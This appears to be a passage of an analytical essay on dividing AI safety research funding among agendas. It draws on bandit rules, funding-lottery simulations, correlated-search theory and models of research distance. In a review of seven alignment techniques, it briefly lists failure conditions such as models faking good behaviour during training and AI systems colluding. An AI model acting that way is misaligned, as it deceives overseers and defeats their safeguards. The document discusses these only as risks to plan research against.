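In *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, Zhuo studied how real laboratories divided their effort. The NIH spent $1.3 billion on the Protein Structure Initiative between 2000 and 2015 to find the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which help researchers design drugs. The initiative's laboratories ran 961,260 trials on 335,553 proteins, each of which was a separate project. A trial had several steps, and a failure at any step meant starting again from the beginning. Ninety-eight per cent of trials failed, and only the first success on each protein had any value.

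Zhuo analysed the choices made from 2005 to 2015 by the four largest laboratories, which ran 85 per cent of the trials. Before 2005 their choices had been mostly ad hoc. From then on they gave one trial each to many proteins, then ran more trials on those that looked important or promising. They did this by judgement, so Zhuo had to infer from their daily records which formula best matched their choices.

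Zhuo first reconstructed what each laboratory believed on each day by training a machine-learning model on earlier trials. The laboratories had published papers on using such models, which predict a trial's chance of success from hundreds of properties of the protein. A failure on one protein therefore also lowered the estimates for similar ones. Zhuo then assumed that the laboratories valued a success by the criteria the NIH used to evaluate them, such as novelty and biomedical importance, but left the weight of each criterion open. Finally, for each of ten candidate rules, Zhuo found the weights and other settings that made the laboratories' actual choices most probable.

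To check how well each rule fit the data, Zhuo estimated it on the early years of a funding phase and used it to predict the later years. A good rule should assign a high probability to the trials the laboratories went on to run.

| Rule | Average probability given to trials that took place |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 37–56% |
| Greedy | 49–64% |
| Gittins index (approximate) | 50–65% |
| Explore-then-commit | 62–69% |
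| UCB1 | 71–83% |
| UCB1 with a penalty for old projects | 73–87% |

The ranges cover the four laboratories. The last rule gave an average probability of less than 1 per cent to trials that did not take place.

UCB fitted well because its bonus is large for an untried project and drops quickly after the first few trials. In each laboratory at least half of the proteins received a single trial, while a few received dozens, hundreds or thousands. The penalty helped because the laboratories rarely went back to proteins they had left alone for a long time. UCB had an advantage in this comparison, since Zhuo could adjust the size of its bonus and penalty to the data but couldn't adjust the greedy, Gittins and Thompson rules in this way. That advantage can't fully explain the result, because UCB also beat other formulas with the same number of adjustable settings and kept its lead in years that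 Zhuo hadn't used for fitting.

### What other rules would have earned

A rule can describe the laboratories' behaviour accurately without being a good rule. Zhuo therefore simulated 2005 to 2015 again under four alternatives, with the same number of trials per day and the same proteins arriving on the same dates. A separate model, trained on the complete record, determined whether each simulated trial succeeded. The table gives total rewards relative to the UCB variant, which is set to 100.

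| Rule | California | Illinois | New Jersey | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB variant | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Greedy | 125 | 29 | 35 | −3 |
| Gittins index (approximate) | 110 | 58 | 63 | 6 |
| Thompson sampling | 121 | 71 | 74 | 54 |
| Explore-then-commit | 128 | 57 | 54 | 63 |

The California laboratory would have gained 28 per cent by switching to explore-then-commit, but none of the alternatives would have helped the other three. The greedy rule was never the best, and at three laboratories it was the worst by a wide margin, but in California it would have beaten the rule that the laboratory seems to have used. An earlier draft, *Exploit or Explore?* (Zhuo, 2022), estimated that output would have fallen by 51 per cent without exploration. That single figure does not show how much the results vary between laboratories.

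Zhuo can't explain why California was different, because four laboratories are too few to compare, though California ran about nine trials per protein and the others ran two or three. The New York figures are the least reliable because more than half of its successful trials have dates that are missing or out of order. Rewards in the simulation can be negative because a laboratory must use all its trials, even on proteins it values negatively.

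The greedy rule did poorly largely because the laboratories misjudged each protein's chance of success. In another simulation, Zhuo gave them perfect knowledge of those chances. At the Illinois laboratory, the greedy rule then earned 191 on the same scale, while the UCB variant earned 123. As Zhuo added larger random errors to the estimates, the greedy rule's reward fell to 164, 108 and then 75, while the UCB variant's never fell below 117. The greedy rule is therefore the better choice for a laboratory with very accurate estimates but risky otherwise, although in California even large errors barely affected its reward.

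Adopting a structured rule earlier would also have helped in California. Explore-then-commit, if started after one year of ad hoc choices instead of five, would have earned rewards 43 per cent higher than the UCB variant with the actual start date. The other laboratories showed no clear improvement.

These gains depend on simulated outcomes, and Zhuo averaged only three runs for each rule. Zhuo also measured rewards by the laboratories' inferred priorities, which may differ from what was best for society. The NIH, outside researchers and the laboratories all nominated proteins for the list. Zhuo did not model how they chose, though improving the list might have mattered more than improving the rule for selecting from it.

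### Peer review and lotteries on a changing landscape

In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, the philosopher Shahar Avin simulated a funder whose choice of projects changes what is left to discover. The research field is a square grid on which each point represents a possible project. Neighbouring points represent similar projects, and a point's height represents the importance of what the project would find. Each simulation starts with hills in random places. Researchers stand on the grid, work on grants lasting two to seven years and report only when the grant ends. They then apply to move to the highest adjacent point, competing with newcomers who start at random points. On average, one application in five succeeds, and researchers whose applications fail leave the field.

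Avin compared five ways of choosing the winners over 50 simulated years:

- The ideal rule funds the most important projects, using perfect knowledge that no real funder has.
- Peer review does the same, but only among projects within two steps of past work. It rejects anything less familiar.
- A lottery ignores importance altogether.
- A closed shop renews the original researchers and admits nobody new.
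- A mixed rule, which Avin calls triage, gives half of the money by peer review and half by lottery to projects too unfamiliar for reviewers to judge.

Avin based the limit of two steps on a study of how reviewers scored real proposals. Scores were highest when about half of a proposal's key terms were new to the literature and dropped sharply when more than 70 per cent were new.

Research also changes the landscape. A completed project leaves nothing more to find at its point on the grid. A major discovery lowers the value of similar projects, because they are no longer new, and creates a new hill elsewhere.

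The lottery beat peer review on large landscapes, those with about 10,000 or more possible projects. *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, a shorter earlier version of the study, found that the lottery did slightly worse than methods based on past results when the grid had 2,500 projects and far better when it had 250,000. Peer review kept researchers close to hills they had already found, while the lottery sent some of them elsewhere. When all three kinds of change were present, the lottery and the mixed rule did about as well on large landscapes as the ideal rule. The ideal rule is based on each project's actual current value, which gives no reason to send researchers in advance to the places where new hills will appear.

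Peer review improved when Avin let reviewers judge less familiar projects. The lottery beat peer review when reviewers could see two or three steps from past work, but lost its advantage as they saw further. The mixed rule still beat peer review when they could see four or five steps, so it seems a safer choice than a pure lottery for a funder that doesn't know how good its reviewers are.

A funder might still prefer peer review because its individual grants are more predictable. Avin found that it protected against very poor grants when finishing a project left nothing more to find there without affecting other projects, but not when discoveries also made similar work less valuable and opened new areas of valuable research.

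The lottery succeeds partly because of how newcomers enter the model. They start at random points and replace everyone who fails to win a grant, so a lottery brings in a steady supply of new ideas. Sakamoto changed both assumptions so that researchers left only after two rounds without any work, and newcomers could either come from another field with an unrelated project or start where an existing researcher was. Sakamoto also added equal shares for all researchers, as when universities receive block grants, and let the funder combine either equal shares or a lottery with competitive funding for the researchers who had recently found the most.

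When all newcomers came from other fields, the best plan put roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the money into competition, and it made little difference whether the rest was given out by lottery or in equal shares. When all newcomers came from existing groups, equal shares worked considerably better than the lottery because they gave researchers on unpromising ground time to reach a new hill. Under the lottery, most of these researchers ran out of money on the way. In this case, the best long-run plan put only 20 to 40 per cent of the money into competition. Sakamoto assumes that half the money buys half the work, which favours equal shares. If research needs a minimum grant, dividing the money among everyone may pay for very little work.

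Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single idealised model. The simulation assumes that everyone is equally able, that every project succeeds, and that an experienced team has no advantage over a new one. The last assumption favours the lottery, which renews few grants. Tham's finding that NIH laboratories cut staff spending when their grants lapsed suggests that breaking up teams does real harm.

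### Slow feedback in safety research

The main difference between safety research and protein research is that safety results come back more slowly and are less clear. A protein trial either produced a structure or didn't, and the laboratories made new choices every day. A safety grant may take years, and specialists can still disagree about whether it worked. An interpretability method that succeeds on current models may also fail on later ones.

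Zhuo's greedy rule failed when estimates were inaccurate. Greedy rules would probably have the same weakness in AI safety funding, where a funder's estimates are likely to be much less accurate than predictions based on hundreds of thousands of trials. The 28 per cent gain doesn't apply to safety funding, since it didn't even hold for the other three laboratories.

UCB is harder to use when results take a long time to arrive. Suppose a funder makes four grants a year and each takes two years. If the funder counts only finished grants, the scores stay the same until the next result arrives, so every grant until then goes to the same agenda. If it also counts unfinished grants, an agenda's bonus shrinks before the funder has learned anything from the grant. Thompson sampling works better here because the funder makes a new random draw for each grant, which spreads its money across agendas while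 it waits.

Explore-then-commit may suit slow research best, because the funder doesn't need any results during the first stage. In the example with 40 grants, the funder could make the first 12 at the same time and have all the results after two years, whereas making them one after another and adjusting after each result would take 24 years. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that research comes too late, results that take two years have an 81 per cent chance of arriving in time to be used.

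Avin's results hold even when feedback is slow, since his researchers report only after two to seven years, but they depend on the size of the field. If there are thousands of very different safety projects and few people to work on them, the simulations favour setting some money aside for proposals that reviewers find hard to judge. If most worthwhile projects resemble ones already tried, reviewers' judgement is more useful. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. The simulations also give no reliable figure for how much to set aside, because Avin tried only an even split and the best split in Sakamoto's model varied widely depending on where new researchers came from.

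## Agendas that share results or assumptions

Weitzman's rule and the Gittins index require agendas to be independent, but research results often carry over from one project to another, as they did between similar proteins in Zhuo's laboratories. Safety agendas are also linked when several rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work.

One change to the example with A, B and C shows the effect. As before, A has an even chance of being worth 10, B is worth 6 for certain, C has a one in ten chance of being worth 40, and each pilot costs 1. But A and C now both rely on the assumption that, say, AI systems represent concepts such as honesty in a form that researchers can find. This assumption has an even chance of being true. If it is true, A always succeeds and C succeeds with probability 0.2. If it is false, both fail. C doesn't use A's results, so the funder can run either pilot first.

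If the funder starts with A and it succeeds, C is worth trying, because it now has a one in five chance of improving 10 to 40. If A fails, C must fail too, so the funder goes straight to B. The average gain is

0.5 × (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 − 2) + 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 4 = 9.0.

The old order starts with C, moves to A if C fails, and then to B if A fails as well. C succeeds 10 per cent of the time, A alone succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and both fail in the remaining half of cases. The average gain is

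0.1 × (40 − 1) + 0.4 × (10 − 2) + 0.5 × (6 − 3) = 8.6.

| First pilot | Average gain without the link | Average gain with the link |
|---|---|---|
| C | 8.85 | 8.6 |
| A | 8.75 | 9.0 |
| B | 8.3 | 8.5 |

The link slightly lowers the average value of the best agenda, from 11.2 to 11.0, because A and C now succeed together 10 per cent of the time instead of 5, and the funder can use only one of them. Starting with A more than makes up for this loss by reducing the number of pilots the funder needs from an average of 2.45 to exactly two every time.

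Each agenda has the same cost and the same odds in both versions, so its reservation value is also the same (30 for C, 8 for A and 5 for B). Any other number that the funder computes from one agenda's own state would also be the same. But the best first pilot is C in one version and A in the other. In the version where A is the best first pilot, part of its value is what it reveals about C, and no index computed from A alone can include that.

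An agenda can be worth piloting even when its own method has no value. Suppose A's method is worthless whatever its pilot finds, but the pilot still shows whether the shared assumption is true. Without A's pilot, the best plan for B and C is worth 7.5. Seeing A's result for free would raise this to 8.0, because half the time the funder would learn that C must fail and save the cost of C's pilot. The funder should therefore pay up to 0.5 for A's pilot, although A's reservation value is negative.

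### Updating several estimates at once

A funder needs joint beliefs, which assign probabilities to combinations of outcomes, to account for links between agendas. The example has only three combinations: both A and C succeed, only A succeeds, or neither does. With many agendas the list becomes too long to manage, so researchers often assume that uncertainty follows a bell curve and describe the links with a correlation between each pair of agendas.

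The knowledge gradient is a rule for choosing what to test under such beliefs. For each agenda x, the funder computes

KG(x) = E[best estimate after a project on x] − best estimate now,

and runs the project with the highest result. "Best estimate" means the expected value of whichever agenda looks best at that point. *A sequential transit network design algorithm with optimal learning under correlated beliefs* (2023) uses the rule to plan public transport. When beliefs are unrelated, a spreadsheet is enough to compute it, according to *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020), which explains it as a trade-off between how good an experiment looks and how uncertain its result is.

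*The Knowledge Gradient Policy Using A Sparse Additive Belief Model* (2015) reviews a version of the knowledge gradient policy that Frazier, Powell and Dayanik developed for correlated beliefs. After each project, the funder revises its estimates for every correlated agenda and takes these revisions into account when choosing the next project.

For example, let F be a method for small models and G a version of it for large ones. The funder estimates that F is worth 5 and G is worth 6. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The funder can also choose a reliable agenda that is certain to be worth 6. A project on F measures F's value with an error whose standard deviation is 2.

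If the project gives a result of 9, the funder raises its estimate of F halfway to that result, to 7, because its prior belief and the measurement are equally uncertain. It raises its estimate of G by 80 per cent as much, to 7.6, and now prefers G to the reliable agenda without having tested G. A funder that treated F and G as unrelated would value a project on F at 0.20, but taking the correlation into account raises the value to 0.45. A project on G itself would be worth 0.56, so a project on F is worth more per dollar if it costs less than four fifths as much as one on G.

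The benefit shrinks with each project. After one project on F, the correlation between the two estimates falls from 0.8 to about 0.69, because the funder has resolved some of their shared uncertainty. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) notes the same tendency in repeated trials. It also warns that comparisons of rules on correlated problems can mislead, because a rule that normally explores too much may improve after any change that makes it greedier, even one unrelated to correlation.

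The rule's main weakness, even with accurate joint beliefs, is that it accounts for only one project ahead. In the linked example, if the funder may adopt an agenda untested, the highest estimate at the start is 6, for B. The knowledge gradient is 3.4 for a pilot on C and 2 for a pilot on A, as in the version without the link. A success with A would raise C's expected value from 4 to 8, but the funder would still prefer A, at 10, so the information about C adds nothing to A's knowledge gradient. That information helps only with the decision whether to pilot C, which comes one step later. A funder following the rule would start with C and gain 9.1 on average, whereas starting with A would gain 9.5.

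### Weitzman's rule with linked values

The other approach is to keep Weitzman's rule and recompute the reservation values as results come in. *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2020) gave the first algorithms with a proven guarantee for linked boxes, and Gergatsouli and Tzamos later showed that Weitzman's rule has a better guarantee.

Both papers study a version in which the searcher minimises cost. For instance, an online shopper wants the sum of the price and the effort spent searching to be as low as possible. Prices on competing websites tend to move together, so each price the shopper sees is evidence about the others.

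Chawla and colleagues compare their main algorithm with the best partially adaptive plan, which opens boxes in an order set in advance but can stop at any point. The best fully adaptive plan also uses earlier results to choose each box, but a searcher that has to learn the links between boxes from past examples cannot feasibly find it. For example, the prices in the first few boxes could encode the location of a free item. A searcher that knew the code could go straight to the item, but learning an arbitrary code would require seeing nearly every combination of prices.

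The algorithm first looks for an order that quickly reaches a good box in most scenarios, then applies a stopping rule from the ski-rental problem, in which a skier must decide when to stop renting and buy. Its total cost is at most 9.22 times that of the best partially adaptive plan. Using recomputed reservation values, Gergatsouli and Tzamos lowered this factor to 4.428 if the searcher updates only on not having stopped yet, or 5.828 if it updates on the exact value it found. Both factors are worst-case upper bounds, so the higher one doesn't mean that the second method, which uses more information, performs worse in practice.

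In the linked example, recomputing the reservation values still leads to the wrong first pilot, because C starts with the highest value, at 30. If C fails, A's chance of success falls from 50 to 44 per cent and its reservation value from 8 to 7.75, which is still above B's 5. The funder therefore follows the old order and gains 8.6. This is the most that any partially adaptive plan can gain, and the theorem compares the rule with plans of that class. The plan worth 9.0 is outside the class because it pilots A first, then C if A succeeds or B if A fails.

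The guarantee is also of little use to a funder that wants to maximise value. We can restate the example as a cost problem by adding the cost of the pilots to the amount by which the agenda in use falls short of 40. The best partially adaptive plan then costs 31.4, so a guarantee within a factor of 4.428 allows a plan that costs up to 139, while funding nothing costs only 40. Chawla and colleagues prove that when the searcher maximises value minus search costs, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant share of what even the best fixed plan achieves.

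### How far to go from what is known

Agendas are often linked because their questions are similar. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025) models research in which answering one question informs nearby ones. Questions lie along a line, and their answers follow a Brownian path, a random curve that tends to move further from its starting value the longer it runs. A known answer therefore helps predict the answers to similar questions more than those to distant ones.

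In Carnehl and Schneider's model, if only one answer is known, the variance of society's best guess about another question equals that question's distance d from the known one. Society acts on the guess if the variance is below a threshold q, and otherwise takes a safe option that gains nothing. For a question between two known answers that are X apart, the variance falls to d(X − d)/X because both answers provide evidence. A discovery at distance d beyond the frontier of knowledge is worth d − d²/(6q), for d up to 4q.

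| Distance from the nearest known answer (with q = 1) | Value of the discovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.15 |

An answer close to existing knowledge helps with few new questions, while a very distant one leaves the questions in between too uncertain to act on. Beyond the frontier, the best distance from existing knowledge is 3. If two known answers are 6 apart, however, answering the question midway between them is worth 1.85, more than answering any question beyond the frontier. An earlier draft, *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021), finds that filling a gap is better than going beyond the frontier once the gap is longer than about 4.3.

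Research takes effort and can fail, and in the model a more uncertain question needs more effort for the same chance of success. Researchers rewarded for the immediate value of their discoveries therefore choose questions between 2 and 3 steps out. A funder that cares about later discoveries may prefer a "moonshot", which Carnehl and Schneider define as a question more than 3 steps out. Its answer is worth less at first, but it lets the next researcher work between two known answers, where success is more likely.

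One of their numerical cases, which assumes that the funder can guarantee the first discovery, shows the trade-off. A first step of 3 is worth 1.5, and the next researcher attempts a step of 2.4, worth 1.44, and succeeds 72 per cent of the time. A moonshot of 6 is worth 1.15, but the next researcher attempts the midpoint, worth 1.85, and succeeds 85 per cent of the time. Without discounting, the first two steps are worth 2.72 on average with the moonshot and 2.53 with the step of 3.

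Over these two steps, the moonshot is better only if the funder gives the second step at least 65 per cent of the weight of the first. Short timelines could therefore favour the shorter step. If the second step takes three years and there is a 10 per cent yearly chance that research comes too late, its weight is 73 per cent and the moonshot is better. At 20 per cent a year, the weight is 51 per cent and the shorter step is better. The choice also depends on the cost of research. If it is very low, researchers already choose well, and if it is very high, nobody is likely to fill the gap. Carnehl and Schneider also find that "marsshots", discoveries very far from existing knowledge, are too disconnected to help the next researcher.

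A real funder can't guarantee the first discovery. The 2021 draft considers a funder with a fixed budget to divide between grants, which lower the cost of research in advance, and prizes for answering difficult questions. The budget is too small to remove the cost of research entirely, and researchers choose their own questions. Grants make distant questions cheaper, but grants alone never persuade a researcher to go as far as 3, where immediate value is highest, because the researcher still bears some of the cost. Moonshots therefore require prizes, and even then the funder has to weigh a more valuable discovery against a higher risk of getting none. In one example, a funder that cares only about the next discovery splits its money between grants and prizes, while one with a discount factor of 0.9 spends everything on prizes.

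Carnehl and Schneider explain in a note that the December 2024 version of the paper leaves analysis of what grants cost for future research, so the results on a limited budget rest on the draft. If these results hold for AI safety, a funder that gives only ordinary grants and lets researchers choose their questions should expect work close to what is already known.

In the model, unlike in the linked example, later researchers don't learn from failed attempts, so they repeat the same choice and fail again. A safety funder that requires its grantees to report failures has an advantage over these researchers because it can skip C when A fails.

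### Safeguards that fail together

Links between agendas also matter after the research is finished, when a developer relies on several safeguards at once. If each of three safeguards works 60 per cent of the time and any one is enough to prevent a disaster, together they prevent it in 93.6 per cent of cases (1 − 0.4³), provided they fail independently. If they always fail together, they prevent it in only 60 per cent of cases, the same as one safeguard alone.

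Most real cases probably lie in between. The middle column below shows a case where all the safeguards share an assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, they all fail. Otherwise they fail independently. Each safeguard still works 60 per cent of the time overall.

| Number of safeguards | Independent | 10% chance of a common failure | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
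| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 86.7% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 89.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 90.0% | 60% |

When the safeguards share an assumption, adding more of the same kind cannot raise protection above 90 per cent. A fourth would raise it from 86.7 to 88.9 per cent, while a different safeguard that works only 40 per cent of the time but doesn't depend on the assumption would raise it to 92 per cent. A funder could therefore gain more by backing a weaker method that fails for different reasons.

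Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far current methods share their weaknesses. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, mostly through training:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that human raters prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the raters with an AI system that follows written principles.
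- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- Debate has two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
- Iterated amplification has a human split hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined work.
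- Scientist AI, the approach that LawZero is pursuing, explains observations and answers questions without having goals of its own.

For each technique, Dung and Mai judged whether seven conditions would create a real chance of failure. Their table gives these results:

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the extra cost or weaker performance | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
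| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
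| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, have almost the same weaknesses. RLHF is vulnerable to five of the conditions, and the other two share all five vulnerabilities, so adding them to RLHF removes none of its weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because at least one of the two withstands each condition except the last. However, nobody has shown that they work together, and Dung and Mai know of no highly capable model trained with debate.

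Scientist AI and amplification have few weaknesses in the table, but developers have the least incentive to use them. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and amplification needs a lot of human work. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects are better placed to pursue these methods because they face less competitive pressure. They also favour research on how good behaviour carries over to new situations, since six of the seven techniques depend on it.

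These conclusions rest on the judgement of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. Some entries in their table are debatable given their own text. They describe extreme capabilities as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text but mark this as unclear in the table. They also write that amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but rule this out in the table. They left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which may fail for different reasons.

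A larger problem for a funder is that the table shows whether a condition could defeat a technique but not how likely the condition is. In the example with three safeguards, a 10 per cent chance of a common failure reduced protection from 93.6 to 86.7 per cent. A 1 per cent chance would reduce it only to 92.9 per cent, but both cases would look the same in the table. Two techniques with the same weakness also might not fail on the same occasions. For example, a sudden jump in capabilities might be large enough to defeat one but not the other. The table is therefore more useful for finding pairs of agendas whose links deserve study than for setting their shares of the budget.

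### Breadth against depth

Krakovna argues for diversification and suggests judging a research agenda by whether it covers reasonable assumptions that other teams leave out. Her example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose theoretical work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

She compared teams' views on whether future AI will resemble existing systems, whether researchers should specify what they want from an AI system directly or have the system learn it from data, and whether a single unified system is easier to make safe than one built from separate parts. In 2017 she thought too few people were working on systems with separate parts, or on the possibility that future AI would be only moderately similar to AI at the time. The same questions could help a funder today, although different answers may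 now be neglected.

Her test rewards an agenda for being different but leaves out how much money it needs. With a fixed budget, each additional agenda leaves less for the others. In a simple case, two agendas rely on separate assumptions, each with a 50 per cent chance of being true. An agenda that receives the whole budget has an 80 per cent chance of success if its assumption is true, so funding only one agenda gives a 40 per cent chance of success.

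| Chance of success on half the budget, if the assumption is true | Chance that at least one agenda succeeds |
|---|---|
| 60% | 51% |
| 45% | 40% |
| 30% | 28% |

Splitting the money is better only if half the budget buys more than about 45 per cent, or slightly over half of what the full budget buys. Research that can start small may meet this condition, but research that needs a large team or expensive computing before it produces anything probably won't. If both agendas relied on the same assumption, splitting would help much less. Even in the most favourable row, the chance of success would be 42 per cent instead of 51.

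Carnehl and Schneider's model also gives some support to depth. After a moonshot, researchers may fail to fill the gap it opened, and a funder that can intervene only occasionally must choose between finishing that work and starting a new moonshot. Finishing is better when chances to intervene are rare and researchers are otherwise likely to keep succeeding, because the unfinished gap delays all the work that would follow. Starting a new moonshot can be better if the original one was short, since researchers who finish it are likely to get stuck again soon.

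How much a funder should diversify also depends on whether it can respond to results. Under a hard budget of two pilots, choosing A and C in advance is worth 8.5 on average if they are independent and 8.0 if they share an assumption. B and C are still the best fixed pair. But a funder that can wait for A's result does better when A and C are linked. It pilots C if A succeeds and B if A fails, which is worth

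0.5 × (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10) + 0.5 × 6 = 11.0,

compared with 9.5 for the best adaptive plan when they are independent. A funder that must commit all its money at once therefore has good reason to avoid agendas with a common assumption. One that can pay in stages may want to start with the agenda that tests the assumption most cheaply, and keep enough money back to act on the answer.

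## Agendas that need or replace one another

When two agendas rely on the same assumption, the funder learns something about one from a result on the other. Even without such a link, the value of one agenda can depend on whether the other succeeds. Two agendas are complements if success with one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. At one extreme, the funder needs both, as with a monitor and a test of what could evade it. At the other, either one is enough, as with alternative ways of detecting deception.

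### Which agenda to try first

Suppose agenda X takes one month and succeeds with probability 0.9, while agenda Y takes four months and succeeds with probability 0.5. The two are independent, and the funder learns whether an agenda has succeeded only when it is finished.

If the funder needs both, it can stop as soon as one fails. Starting with Y takes 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 months of work on average, and starting with X takes 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. If the funder needs only one, it can stop at the first success. Starting with X then takes 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 months on average, and starting with Y takes 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. The order does not affect the chance of success, which is 45 per cent if the funder needs both and 95 per cent if it needs only one.

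Let t be the time an agenda takes and p its chance of success. When the funder needs both, starting with X takes less work if

t_X + p_X t_Y < t_Y + p_Y t_X, which is the same as (1 − p_X)/t_X > (1 − p_Y)/t_Y.

If both agendas must succeed, the funder should start with Y, which has the higher probability of failure per month (0.125, compared with 0.1 for X). If either one is enough, it should start with X, which has the higher probability of success per month (0.9, compared with 0.125 for Y).

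Both rules work for any number of independent agendas. Swapping two adjacent agendas doesn't affect the work done before them or the chance of having to continue after them, so the funder can sort the whole list by comparing agendas two at a time. Each rule is therefore an index, although whether to start still depends on the whole list. If A, B and C are all needed, the best order is C, A, B, which costs 1.15 on average. All three succeed one time in twenty, so the attempt is worthwhile if success is worth more than 23. In the reverse order, the average cost is 2.5 and success would have to be worth more than 50.

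The funder could also back X and Y at the same time and stop the second if the first result settles the matter.

| Plan | Average months of work if both are needed | Average months of work if either will do |
|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Y, then X | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Both at once | 4.7 | 2.3 |

If the funder needs both agendas to succeed, funding them in parallel takes 0.2 months more work than funding them one after the other in the best order, and when both succeed the funder has its answer after four months instead of five. If either will do, funding them in parallel takes 0.9 months more work and brings the answer forward by 0.1 months on average. In this example, short timelines are a much better reason to fund agendas in parallel when they are complements than when they are substitutes.

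Many real cases combine the two. Suppose a developer needs a test and a monitor, and there are two rival monitors. Each of the three agendas costs 1 and succeeds half the time. Starting with the test costs 1.75 on average, while starting with a monitor costs 2.25. The test should go first because it has no substitute. The sorting rule also puts the test first if the funder treats the two monitors as one item that fails a quarter of the time and costs 1.5 on average.

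### Steinhardt's version of the rule

*Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) recommends a similar order for the parts of a research project, starting with whatever is most informative per unit of time. Steinhardt used to begin with the easy parts, then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to throw the easy work away. Always starting with the hardest part isn't right either, because people call a task hard both when it is likely to fail and when it takes a long time.

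He measured this in two ways, which can disagree. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If failure shows only at the end of a task, doing the easy task first saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average and doing the hard task first saves 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes, so the easy task should go first.

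The other measure assumes that a failure can show up at any moment, at a constant rate of ln(1/p)/t. The rate is 0.0035 per minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one, so the hard task should go first. For X and Y, both measures put Y first. If failures show up before the work is finished, the average work falls to 3.36 months with Y first and 3.55 with X first.

Steinhardt thought the first measure was impractical for long lists because it required comparing every possible order. Sorting by probability of failure per unit of time only requires comparing neighbouring items. But he warned that real estimates are too poor for precise calculation, and that both assumptions about when failure becomes apparent are probably somewhat wrong. He therefore sorts chances of success into rough bands. As evidence that the approach works, he reports that he made little progress for more than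 a year before adopting it and then finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes also helped.

He expected a larger gain from looking for a quick check on each part before doing any part in full. For example, a researcher who needs a large dataset could first download and inspect a few thousand examples. Suppose a two-week check on Y catches 80 per cent of the cases in which Y would fail, and never rejects a Y that would succeed. If the funder needs both agendas, it should run the check, then X, then Y in full. This takes 3.3 months on average, even if the check doesn't shorten the work on Y. The check saves more than a month, while choosing the right order without it saved only 0.1 months. The check also moves X ahead of the full work on Y, because a Y that has passed is less likely to fail and still takes four months.

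Steinhardt also cautioned against reading too much into a failure, since an experiment may test only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea. A funder may therefore never learn that an agenda has failed, only that it has not worked yet. Suppose Y has a 50 per cent chance of being possible and, if it is possible, a 60 per cent chance of having succeeded by now. If it has not succeeded, the chance that it is possible falls to 29 per cent. When the funder needs both agendas, this also lowers the value of continuing with X.

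Complementary agendas also have to fit together. In one of Steinhardt's examples, a project has three steps and there are ten ways to try each. If researchers can solve the steps separately, they need at most 30 attempts. If a solution to one step works only with particular solutions to the others, there are 1,000 combinations. A funder that backs separate teams on complementary agendas could therefore save a lot of work by having the teams agree early on what each will hand to the other.

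### Dividing a budget

Now suppose the funder must divide its money in advance. Spending x on an agenda gives it a success probability of 1 − e^(−x), so each extra unit of money raises that probability by less than the one before. The budget is 2, and the agendas succeed or fail independently.

If the funder needs both agendas to succeed, the chance of success is (1 − e^(−x))(1 − e^(−(2 − x))), where x is the amount spent on the first agenda. If one success is enough, the chance that both fail is e^(−x) × e^(−(2 − x)) = e^(−2), so the chance of success is about 0.86 whatever x is.

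| Split of the budget | Chance of success if both are needed | Chance of success if either will do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| 2 and 0 | 0 | 0.86 |

The last column is constant because a unit of money removes the same share of the remaining risk whichever agenda it funds. If money were half as effective on the second agenda, a funder that needs only one success should put everything into the first, which again gives 0.86, compared with 0.78 for an equal split. A funder that needs both should give slightly more to the second agenda, about 1.1 out of 2, because it can't succeed without that agenda. If the substitutes shared an assumption, a funder that needs only one success would also have a reason to spread its money, as with safeguards that fail together.

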